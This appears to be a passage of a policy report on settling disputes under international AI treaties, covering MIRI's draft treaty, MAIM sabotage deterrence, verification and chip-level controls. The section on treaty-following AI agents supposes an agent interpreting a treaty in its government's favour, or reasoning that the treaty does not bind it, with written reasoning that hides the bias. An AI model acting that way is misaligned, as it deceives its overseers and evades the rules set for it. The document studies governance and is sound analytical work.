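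## What AI agreements and draft treaties say about disputes

Meyer (2024) points out in *The first international treaty on AI governance* that most international documents on AI are voluntary codes or statements of principle. A government that ignores one breaks no law, so a court would have little to decide. The few binding agreements leave disputes to negotiation, and only unofficial drafts contain stronger procedures for settling them.

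### What governments have agreed so far

The main binding agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, according to GPPi, a think tank in Berlin. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to take effect.

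Article 29 requires parties that disagree about the convention's meaning or application to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which may include the conference of all the parties. One party can't take another to a tribunal, and the article sets out no next step if they fail to agree. The convention is mainly about how AI affects people's rights, and states don't have to apply it to their national security activities, so it would rarely cover the disputes most likely to lead to sabotage or war.

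In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Like the old nuclear commissions, the dialogue and the channel let officials raise concerns, but nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone could settle a dispute. The commissions had a treaty to interpret, whereas the two countries have no agreed limits on AI that either could accuse the other of breaking.

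The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, but not the United States or China. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory accused of skipping a test can answer that the test wasn't appropriate.

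### Two versions of one draft treaty

The fullest draft of a binding treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. There are two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) came out that November. Their clauses on disputes and force are almost identical, but very different bodies would apply them.

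Both versions ban AI training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared facility. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took four or five times as many operations.

One reason for numerical limits is that they leave less to argue about. The drafters define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no accuser could prove about an unfinished system. Article II therefore treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser only has to show how much computing a rival used. The ban on research that advances AI capabilities has no numerical limit, and I expect most honest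 disagreements to be about that ban.

| | Website version | US–China version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with others possible later |
| Votes needed to order an inspection | 8 of 15 | Consensus |
| Votes needed to find a violation | A majority | Consensus |
| Whether a council member can block a case against itself | Not alone | Yes |
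| If nobody answers a request for a monitored training run | It can start after 30 days, unless the agency takes more time | It can't start until US and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing |
| Who checks compliance | Mainly a new international agency | The United States and China separately, helped by a shared technical body |

### From complaint to remedy

A complaint under Article XI begins when one party notifies another of its concern and informs the council. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complainant can ask the council to intervene or request an inspection. The council can share what it knows, send technical staff to collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.

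If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or make the violator give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective action", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or force used to stop forbidden AI development. Neither version provides for a court or an appeal.

The 36-hour and five-day deadlines apply only to the accused party. Article XI sets no deadline for the council's decision, and Article X sets none for the council's response to a request for an inspection. The website version limits the search for consensus to 24 hours, but apparently only for changes to technical rules. There is also no stated penalty if the accused party misses a deadline.

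Article XI also doesn't let the council freeze disputed work while it considers a complaint. Operators of declared facilities must shut down chips whose use inspectors can't verify, which partly substitutes for such interim measures, but a hidden facility would keep running.

### Who can block a case

In the website version, no council member has a veto. The United States would have one vote in 15 on whether it had broken the treaty and whether it had to surrender chips. The Senate seems very unlikely to approve those terms.

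In the US–China version, either power can block an inspection on its own territory and any finding against itself, because no rule makes a council member step aside from its own case. MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It could be neutral in a dispute between, say, Brazil and India, but not in the disputes that matter most, where one of its two members would be accusing the other.

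Other countries fare worse than the United States and China. China can stop a case that Japan brings against it, but Japan has no vote if the United States and China agree that Japan has cheated. The two powers can also agree between themselves to amend the treaty for everyone, whereas in the website version any party can block an amendment.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI. They think major powers will join only if the treaty serves their security interests, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The record of nuclear arms control supports the first point, but it also suggests that a council of two would handle misunderstandings fairly well and deliberate violations badly.

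Both versions also make inspections easier to block than the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled them. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless its council votes to stop it, whereas both versions require the council's approval. Even in the website version, eight members can block an inspection by abstaining.

The inspected state must also approve the individual inspectors, so it could stall by rejecting names unless both sides had already agreed on a list. But once the council has ordered an inspection, the state has only 24 hours to open the site, compared with up to five days under the Convention.

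The separate American and Chinese verification efforts are more promising. The technical body must give both governments everything it learns, including details of declared training runs. In the website version, the agency keeps those details to itself unless it finds a violation. Two rivals with the same records should have fewer false alarms, though each would still have secret intelligence that the other couldn't check.

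### Why the deadlines are short

Scher and colleagues cut the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit for answers to five days because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five may be too long. They hope the process is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before using force.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations before an answer was due. Each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, so at half speed the cluster would take about 56 hours. A run a hundred times larger would take almost eight months, which leaves time for an inspection if the council agrees to one.

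Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's site is training forbidden AI. Destroying the site would cost the government 20, including the retaliation it expects, and it would lose 1,000 if a forbidden project succeeded. If it waits for an inspection that reveals the truth, it has to strike only when the suspicion is correct. But there is a chance, r, that a forbidden project will have become unstoppable by then. The expected loss from waiting is:

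0.3 × [1,000r + 20(1 − r)] = 6 + 294r

Waiting is better than an immediate strike, which carries a loss of 20, only if r is below about 5 percent. Short deadlines help by reducing r, unless the rival can veto the inspection. The government then learns little by waiting, except that the rival refused, and faces the same choice after running the risk.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their deadlines don't solve this. They write that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary for its own security.

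### Force first, review afterwards

Article XII allows a party to take protective action when there is "credible evidence" that someone is building, or is about to build, superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits. The target can be another party, a country that never joined or a private group. The action can be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or a military strike on a data centre.

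The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and can't use the action to seize territory or change a government. It must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. In return, other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

The attacker decides whether the evidence is credible, and it doesn't need the council's permission to attack. Outside emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", it should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The examples don't include a complaint under Article XI. The list is open-ended, so a party could argue that a complaint has to come first, but the text doesn't clearly require one. Almost any suspected training run would count as time-sensitive, so the attacker could usually skip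 these measures.

The council reviews each action afterwards. Under Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council must also report to the conference of all parties, and a majority of the council could condemn the attacker. In the US–China version, an attacker that sits on the council can block the condemnation.

Suppose the United States disables a Chinese data centre and China says the evidence was false. China's promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the conditions, and the council can't rule on whether this one did. Each government can then claim that it acted within the treaty, the United States in attacking and China in responding.

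The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training an AI system is not an armed attack, so the draft needs a broad reading of Article 51 that permits pre-emptive force. Parties could at least say they had agreed to that reading among themselves, but countries outside the treaty have not agreed to it.

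Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated. They prefer to state them because a clear threat deters better and the text can then limit its misuse. This is reasonable, since states would consider using force with or without the clause. Their examples are less reassuring, as one is the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, after which inspectors lost access to the sites.

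The right to take protective action is also worth much more to some parties than to others. Every party has it, but few could disable an American or Chinese data centre and survive the response. Article XII therefore helps states that already have strong cyber forces and long-range weapons, by improving the outcome they can expect if bargaining breaks down.

### Leaving the treaty

Both versions let a party withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Before withdrawing, it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still be a target of protective action afterwards.

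These terms are much harsher than the nuclear treaties' terms, and Scher and colleagues say they go beyond the precedents they could readily find. The terms are meant to stop a state from using its notice period to prepare for a race. But a government that leaves because it feels endangered is unlikely to disarm on its way out, and the terms may discourage governments from joining. The drafters also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

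Finke recommends four months' notice instead, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members with a longer notice period might be overtaken before they could respond. In a set of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent of the notice periods are four months or shorter.

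The two proposals differ because Finke assumes that members can't reliably stop an outsider and may need to resume development themselves. The MIRI draft instead relies on cutting the outsider off from chips and, if that fails, on force. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a party could then normally leave only with every party's consent.

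They also differ on what happens when members can't agree whether AI is safe enough for development to resume. The MIRI draft has no end date, and in the US–China version a deadlock keeps the limits in place. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. An extension needs agreement too, so a deadlock would seem to end the limits and give a state that wants to resume development good reason to hold out.

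The choice of conditions affects how often members will argue about them. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't indicate whether AI is safe. Expert consensus would be a better guide, but members could disagree about which experts count and what they have concluded. Finke sets aside the question of what to do when other members consider a withdrawal illegitimate, as many governments do with North Korea's exit from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

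### A separate judge

Neither version of the MIRI draft separates the body that judges a violation from the one that punishes it. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) does separate them. The paper, written for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a general treaty on shared goals, followed by specific protocols. The protocol on AI safety would have five bodies, including a political council and an adjudicator.

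The adjudicator would hear disputes between states and apply existing international law and any new rules the council adopts. It would send its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties. The council would decide whether to impose them.

This would give an accused state something closer to a fair hearing, and a public finding might help other governments justify sanctions even if the council did nothing. But the decision to penalize a state after a ruling would still be political, as it is when a state that wins at the International Court of Justice asks the Security Council to enforce the judgment. The paper describes the adjudicator only in outline, and the adjudicator's influence would depend heavily on how the council votes.

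Cass-Beggs and colleagues also suggest that when scientists disagree about how dangerous a type of AI is, regulators should be guided by the most cautious reasonable estimate. This rule would settle some arguments before they reached the adjudicator, though governments could still disagree about which estimates are reasonable.

### AI agents that follow a treaty

A different approach is to prevent violations. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. For example, an agent working for a military would refuse an order to attack a power grid protected by the treaty.

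The agent still has to interpret the treaty each time it acts. It could apply the ordinary rules of international law, which call for reading a treaty in good faith, according to the usual meaning of its words and in light of its purpose. Alternatively, the treaty could contain special rules of interpretation and provide arbitrators for hard cases. The agent's reading would guide only its own behaviour and wouldn't bind any court or other state.

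Two states' agents might therefore read the same clause in opposite ways, each in its own government's favour. An agent might even reason that the treaty doesn't apply to it, because it is neither a state nor an official. A clause naming the agents the treaty covers would mostly prevent this. The article also argues that a state should be legally responsible for what its agents do, so that it can't blame a violation on the software.

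An AI model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer, so reading it may not reveal a biased interpretation. The article's more practical suggestion is that governments test the agents on many cases before the treaty takes effect, until every government accepts the results. This would amount to agreeing on an interpreter in advance, much as two states agree on an arbitrator.

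Each government would also need to know that its rival was still using the agents it had tested. Some violations would be much easier to notice than others. A country that didn't receive promised technology would know quickly, but the victim of a cyberattack might never be able to prove whose agent was responsible. A ban on using agents for AI research inside a government's own networks would be even harder to check.

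## What an AI treaty would need to specify

A late ruling is more dangerous under an AI treaty than under a trade agreement, because by then the violator might be far ahead of its rivals or have lost control of its AI. The treaty would therefore have to settle in advance some questions that trade negotiators could leave open.

### Bargaining when a breakdown would be a catastrophe

The bargaining formula gives each side its breakdown payoff plus half of what a settlement saves. Suppose A and B are again dividing 100, but failed talks would now end in a war or an uncontrolled AI system, leaving A at −500 and B at −600. A settlement saves 100 + 500 + 600 = 1,200, so:

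- A's share = −500 + 600 = 100
- B's share = −600 + 600 = 0

A takes the whole stake, even though a disaster would hurt it nearly as much as it would hurt B. The division depends only on the difference between their payoffs in a disaster, and here that difference is small compared with the losses but as large as the stake.

Each side can gain by making threats in this situation. If A can make a breakdown 40 worse for itself and 60 worse for B, A's share rises by 10. B can do the same, so both may spend the talks making a breakdown more catastrophic. Errors also matter more. If each side overestimates the other's loss from a breakdown by a fifth, A will demand 160 and B 50, though they have only 100 to share.

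The formula probably predicts poorly here, since a government offered nothing may well refuse out of pride. But any division of the 100 is far better for both sides than a breakdown, so they mostly need one division to agree on. A ruling can supply that, as in the focal-point account of territorial judgments, provided that both sides expect a breakdown to be a disaster. A government that expects to win an AI race has less reason to follow a panel's ruling.

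Unlike a trade violation, a violation of an AI treaty may be irreversible. The violator can copy a forbidden model, and its researchers will remember how they built it. Compensation would not restore the other side's security. The treaty therefore has to require parties to stop disputed work before the dispute is decided.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also try to manage without a judge. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, described a system of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival's AI project as an imminent threat to its survival would disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. The threat of attack is meant to make rivals hold back. Governments would agree on steps of escalation, discuss which activities would provoke an attack,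 and let each other see into their data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy.

RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose roughly as much by halting its own programme as it would to sabotage, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defences instead of research.

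Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, in which retaliation is more reliable and the victim can tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, so it works even if nobody can trace the sabotage. That is a fair defence of the deterrent, but a state whose data centre has just failed may still retaliate, possibly against the wrong country.

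The hardest problem is probably knowing when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a rival's progress is harder to see than MAIM's proponents assume. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) add that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. They rate the risk of war under such a regime as high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence fails if a key decision-maker hasn't heard of it or doesn't believe in it, and expects technical progress to make any such regime temporary. It concedes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

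Two of these three RAND critics, Mueller and Mazarr, have also worked on alternatives that reduce what a state can lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This focus on resilience conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters worry that a rival will see heavily protected data centres as preparation for a race.

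Under MAIM, each government decides for itself whether its suspicions are justified. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about what would provoke an attack, arguing that courts manage well with words like "reasonable". But courts can use such words because a judge decides what they mean in each case, and MAIM has no judge. They do accept that the more stable versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement. A treaty with both would give states a way to settle a suspicion before acting on it, while keeping the threat of sabotage in case settlement failed.

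### Who complains and who establishes the facts

Any party needs the right to open a case alone, because the accused state will rarely agree to one. Smaller states may be too afraid of a great power to use that right, so the treaty's technical staff should be able to open cases as well. The staff might learn of violations from insiders. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI company's employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, all for the same length of time, so that their employer can't tell who reported something.

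A rival could misuse this right to slow a competitor or try to learn its secrets. To limit misuse, the treaty should require each complaint to name a site and a rule and provide some evidence. A state that repeatedly loses its complaints could also lose its right to automatic pauses for a year or two. The treaty should also specify when a state that withdraws loses its right to complain, which the Iran deal did not do.

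The people who measure what happened should not also decide whether it broke the treaty. A government may accept a measurement that it would reject as part of a guilty verdict, and two rivals that disagree about a rule can still argue from the same facts. But with AI, the choice of measure may largely decide the case. The parties should therefore agree on the test, the material it uses and the margin of error before any dispute, in an annex they can update. Where the annex does not cover a question, the technical staff can report results under each side's method and let the panel choose between them.

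*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that the vast majority of the verification methods it reviewed needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often take their place. An early treaty would therefore depend on inspectors inside data centres. Some companies may get used to admitting outsiders before any treaty exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

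### Deadlines and deadlocks

A deadline is useful only if missing it has a consequence. If the accused state doesn't answer in time, the next step should start without it.

The faster AI could advance, the shorter the deadlines must be. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of MIRI argues that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, while in most projections it would take months or years. If Abecassis is right, no hearing could finish in time, and the treaty would have to ban preparations for a recursion as well. A rushed panel will also make mistakes. The treaty can reduce the harm by rushing only reversible steps, such as saving evidence and pausing a training run, and allowing weeks for the final ruling.

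The ruling should then take effect unless a council of the parties rejects it, perhaps by a two-thirds vote, with neither the accuser nor the accused voting. Under the WTO's reverse consensus, by contrast, the winner can block the rejection of any ruling, however bad. If the treaty has only two members, nobody is left to vote, so a panel with neutral members would have to decide.

A great power will object that a few hostile states could use such a rule to cripple its AI industry. To meet this objection, the treaty could apply the automatic default only to limited steps, such as an inspection or a short pause, and require a vote to approve sanctions. A default that badly hurts one side also gives the other a reason to create a deadlock, so the default should be something both sides can tolerate for a while but neither wants to keep.

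### Pausing before anyone knows the answer

Baker and colleagues list what a verifier could do when the evidence is inconclusive, in rising order of severity:

- Ask the accused for clarification.
- Investigate the suspicious site more closely, with more random samples, interviews or technical tests.
- Use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows. A test that usually reports only yes or no could release more detail, and in the end inspectors could read the accused's code.
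- Demand that some or all of the accused's AI chips stay off during the investigation.
- Apply part of a penalty, or apply a penalty with some probability.

The precautionary pause could be very costly, so it is for extreme cases. It also stops only the chips that inspectors know about. A narrower pause would stop one disputed training run, save the model as it stands and leave existing AI services running.

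Suppose a ten-day pause causes the accused a loss of 3. Without the pause, a forbidden project has a 2 percent chance of becoming unstoppable in that time, which would cause a loss of 1,000 for everyone. If p is the chance that the project is forbidden, the pause prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 × p = 20p. The pause is worthwhile when 20p is more than 3, which means p is above 15 percent, so a panel that waited for proof would act too late.

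At 15 percent, though, most pauses would fall on innocent states. A pause should therefore end on a fixed date unless the panel renews it, and the complainant should pay the cost if its evidence proves false. The accused should also get something in return, such as a promise from the other parties not to sabotage the site while it obeys the pause and admits inspectors. A government certain of the danger might still attack, but the data centre would be idle and have international inspectors inside.

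Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to stop a state from building a large violation out of small ones that are each hard to prove. If a state commits ten small violations and inspectors are 40 percent sure of each, a treaty that punishes only violations they are 90 percent sure of would impose no penalty. If the treaty instead imposed 40 percent of a penalty for each, the state would receive the equivalent of four full penalties. A serious objection is that an honest state with ten equally suspicious readings would receive the same punishment. The partial penalty could instead be extra inspections, which would burden an honest state much less than a guilty one.

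Baker and colleagues also note that the treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Otherwise a state's best way to keep the evidence ambiguous would be to refuse access.

### Remedies and appointments

Because money can't undo a violation, the remedy should take away as much of the violator's advantage as possible. If a forbidden training run used 60 days of a data centre's time, the treaty could require the violator to seal the model and leave the centre idle for 120 days. Other parties could stop selling it chips in the meantime. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse.

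The violator would still keep what its researchers had learned, and perhaps a hidden copy of the model. But the idle time gives others a chance to catch up, and the treaty can impose further restrictions if the copy is found. The treaty should also state what must happen before anyone may use force. A reasonable minimum would be a complaint and either a refused inspection or a defied pause, so that an attacker could not skip the procedure by calling the matter urgent.

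None of this works if the panel has no members. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working, and the UN's expert panel on Iran never started, because appointments needed consensus. Under an AI treaty, members could stay in office until their successors arrive, and a named outsider could fill any seat left empty for 30 days. A blocked budget could also stop the panel, so funding should continue at the previous year's level if the parties can't agree on a new budget.

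Governments might then be unable to remove judges who interpret the treaty too broadly, which is the American complaint about the Appellate Body. Limiting judges to a single term would help, as would letting a large majority of the parties overrule an interpretation for future cases.

### Secrets and exit

Almost any accused state could say truthfully that its data centre does military work. If that ended the case, the treaty would cover very little. A better clause would let the state protect particular information but require it to offer another way of answering the question, as managed access does in chemical weapons inspections. If the state offered nothing, the panel could draw its own conclusions.

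The inspected state has reason to worry, since a copied model could be worth billions and might expose military plans. Inspectors could test the model on a computing cluster that both sides guard, and take away only the result. Scher and Thiergart warn that the security features of existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so physical guards would matter at first. For later designs, *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with two security processors in a row, one made by each bloc. The chip locks if their outputs differ, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor.

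A state should be able to leave the treaty but not to escape a case by leaving. Any pause should continue through the notice period, and the panel should keep its power over earlier violations. The treaty should also bar a state from suspending the disputes procedure while remaining a party, since India and Russia both stopped taking part in treaty procedures without formally withdrawing. These rules won't stop a determined state from leaving, but if it must first refuse an inspection and defy a pause, the others will know what it is doing and have some time to respond.

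### A dispute over a capability limit

Limits on computing power are fairly easy to check, but they become outdated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their proposed limit will become more capable as algorithms improve. States may therefore prefer to limit capability itself, and AI companies have begun to discuss how to measure it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use perplexity to set limits they would not pass until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Pachocki argued that it could "inform shared safety standards", as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In practice, companies use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.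 OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. A company can also change its measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

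oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so numbers from different companies are not comparable.

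A treaty would need a shared test that uses text only the technical staff hold. Even then, a state trying to stay within the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, and might, for example, leave certain material out of the early training and add it later. The treaty should therefore use a second measure, such as practical tasks that inspectors give to the finished model. Kaplan also recommends combining several measures.

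Suppose A and B have agreed not to train a model with a loss below 0.70 on the shared test, and that a score above 160 on the practical tasks triggers a review. B has intelligence that A's newest model has reached a loss of 0.68, but A says the loss is 0.71. The same dispute could arise under either of two versions of the treaty, one with the clauses above and one whose council, which includes A, decides everything by consensus.

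| Time after the complaint | With the clauses above | With consensus voting |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | B names the site, the model and the rule | B does the same |
| Hour 6 | A must save the model and its training records | A has no duty to save anything |
| Hour 24 | The training run pauses, because the panel has not voted to prevent it | A votes against a pause, and training continues |
| Hour 48 | Inspectors test the saved model | A votes against an inspection |
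| Hour 72 | The test gives 0.71 in A's format and 0.69 in the treaty's | A publishes its own result of 0.71 |
| Hour 120 | A second test on new text gives 0.695, and the practical score is 163 | B must decide whether to wait any longer |
| Hour 216 | The panel rules, and its ruling stands unless the council rejects it | The council is still deadlocked |

The second test doesn't settle whether A broke the limit. If its standard error is 0.01, a result of 0.695 means roughly a 69 percent chance that the true loss is below 0.70. A panel should hesitate to call that a violation. But the practical score triggers a review, so the panel can keep the model sealed and let inspectors read the records of its later training. It can also require everyone to use the treaty's format from now on, and it can test B's best model the same way.

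A and B may well settle before hour 216, because both can roughly predict the ruling once the second result is in. A could offer to keep the model sealed for 60 days if B withdraws the word "violation". They would be bargaining in the shadow of the law, and the pause would prevent either side from gaining by dragging out the talks.

Under consensus voting, B learns almost nothing in five days except that A refused an inspection. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to strike a suspected site, waiting for an inspection carried an expected loss of 6 + 294r, where r is the chance that a forbidden project becomes unstoppable in the meantime, compared with a loss of 20 for an immediate strike. If r rises by one percentage point for each day of training, the loss from waiting reaches 20.7 on day five, and striking becomes the better choice for B. Because B has no inspection to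 wait for, its loss from waiting is even higher than the formula gives. If the pause takes effect at hour 24, r stops at about 1 percent and the loss from waiting stays near 9.

In that example, B thought A was 70 percent likely to be innocent. A's veto would protect it from an adverse ruling but not from an attack based on a mistake. This is probably the best argument to make to a great power that wants a veto.

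The argument is weaker if A is strong enough that attacking it would do B great harm. If B would lose 200 by striking instead of 20, it would do better to wait until r reached about 58 percent, which would take almost two months of training on the same assumptions. A nuclear power in A's position might reasonably expect B to hold back for that long, and so might keep its veto.

### Whether a great power would obey

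A harder objection is that no great power will let a panel decide a question on which its survival may depend. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case and China ignored the South China Sea award when much less was at stake. Better voting rules won't get a government to accept a panel's decision if it believes stopping its AI programme would be fatal.

Aarne and Petrie model when two rival blocs would keep an AI agreement. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each bloc, winning the race a value of W, and losing or catastrophe a value of 0. A bloc that breaks the agreement first then expects:

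W × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after breaking the agreement first

If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a bloc, winning the race is worth W, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, the bloc keeps the agreement when W times its chance of winning times the chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1. If W is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, each bloc keeps the agreement as long as breaking it first gives less than about a 74 percent chance of winning. If W is 2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent. When the other side discovers the breach quickly, it can resume its own work at once, and the violator's chance of winning stays close to half.

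A procedure could help even if it never forced anyone to obey. Fast inspections reduce the head start a government can gain by cheating, and a refused inspection gives the other side warning within days. But whether the agreement holds depends on what leaders believe. A government that sees no danger of catastrophe and values winning the race more than twice as much as the agreement would break it even if cheating were detected quickly. Assuming that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it may be, since a government might prefer second place to extinction.

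### Chips that let rivals stop each other's work

Hardware could make a treaty less dependent on voluntary compliance. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report how an owner used the chip or refuse to run certain work. The chips might also need regular operating licences, signed by several governments, to keep running. Each bloc could then stop much of the other's AI computing without a cyberattack or a missile, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a less explosive version of MAIM.

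In the dispute between A and B, such chips could enforce the pause at hour 24 even if A objected. The voting default would also matter more, because the chips would carry it out automatically. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every major power must sign each update to the rules, and an update expires after perhaps three months. If the powers can't agree on the next one, a majority of them can extend the old rules. Without that option, any one power could lock all the chips by refusing to sign, and could use that threat to demand concessions.

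If there are only three powers, though, two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If any one power could extend the old rules, it could agree to stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. A third option is for expired chips to fall back to a basic service that can run approved models but not develop new ones. This would be the best default for a treaty, since a deadlock would stop the dangerous work without shutting down hospitals and banks, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

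The greatest danger is that one state secretly breaks the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any change to the rules, so its rivals would stay bound by them while it did not. Aarne and Petrie think this risk could make binding hardware rules unacceptable to many key states. They conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because a state that discovered cheating could respond at once, without first having to remove the controls on its own chips.

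A more modest scheme might be easier to accept. The chips would only report on their use, and the power to stop them would be limited to a few registered data centres that train new models. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the hardware in under two years and add it to existing chips. The scheme still wouldn't reach hidden data centres, so states would have to keep tracking where chips go and looking for any that disappear.
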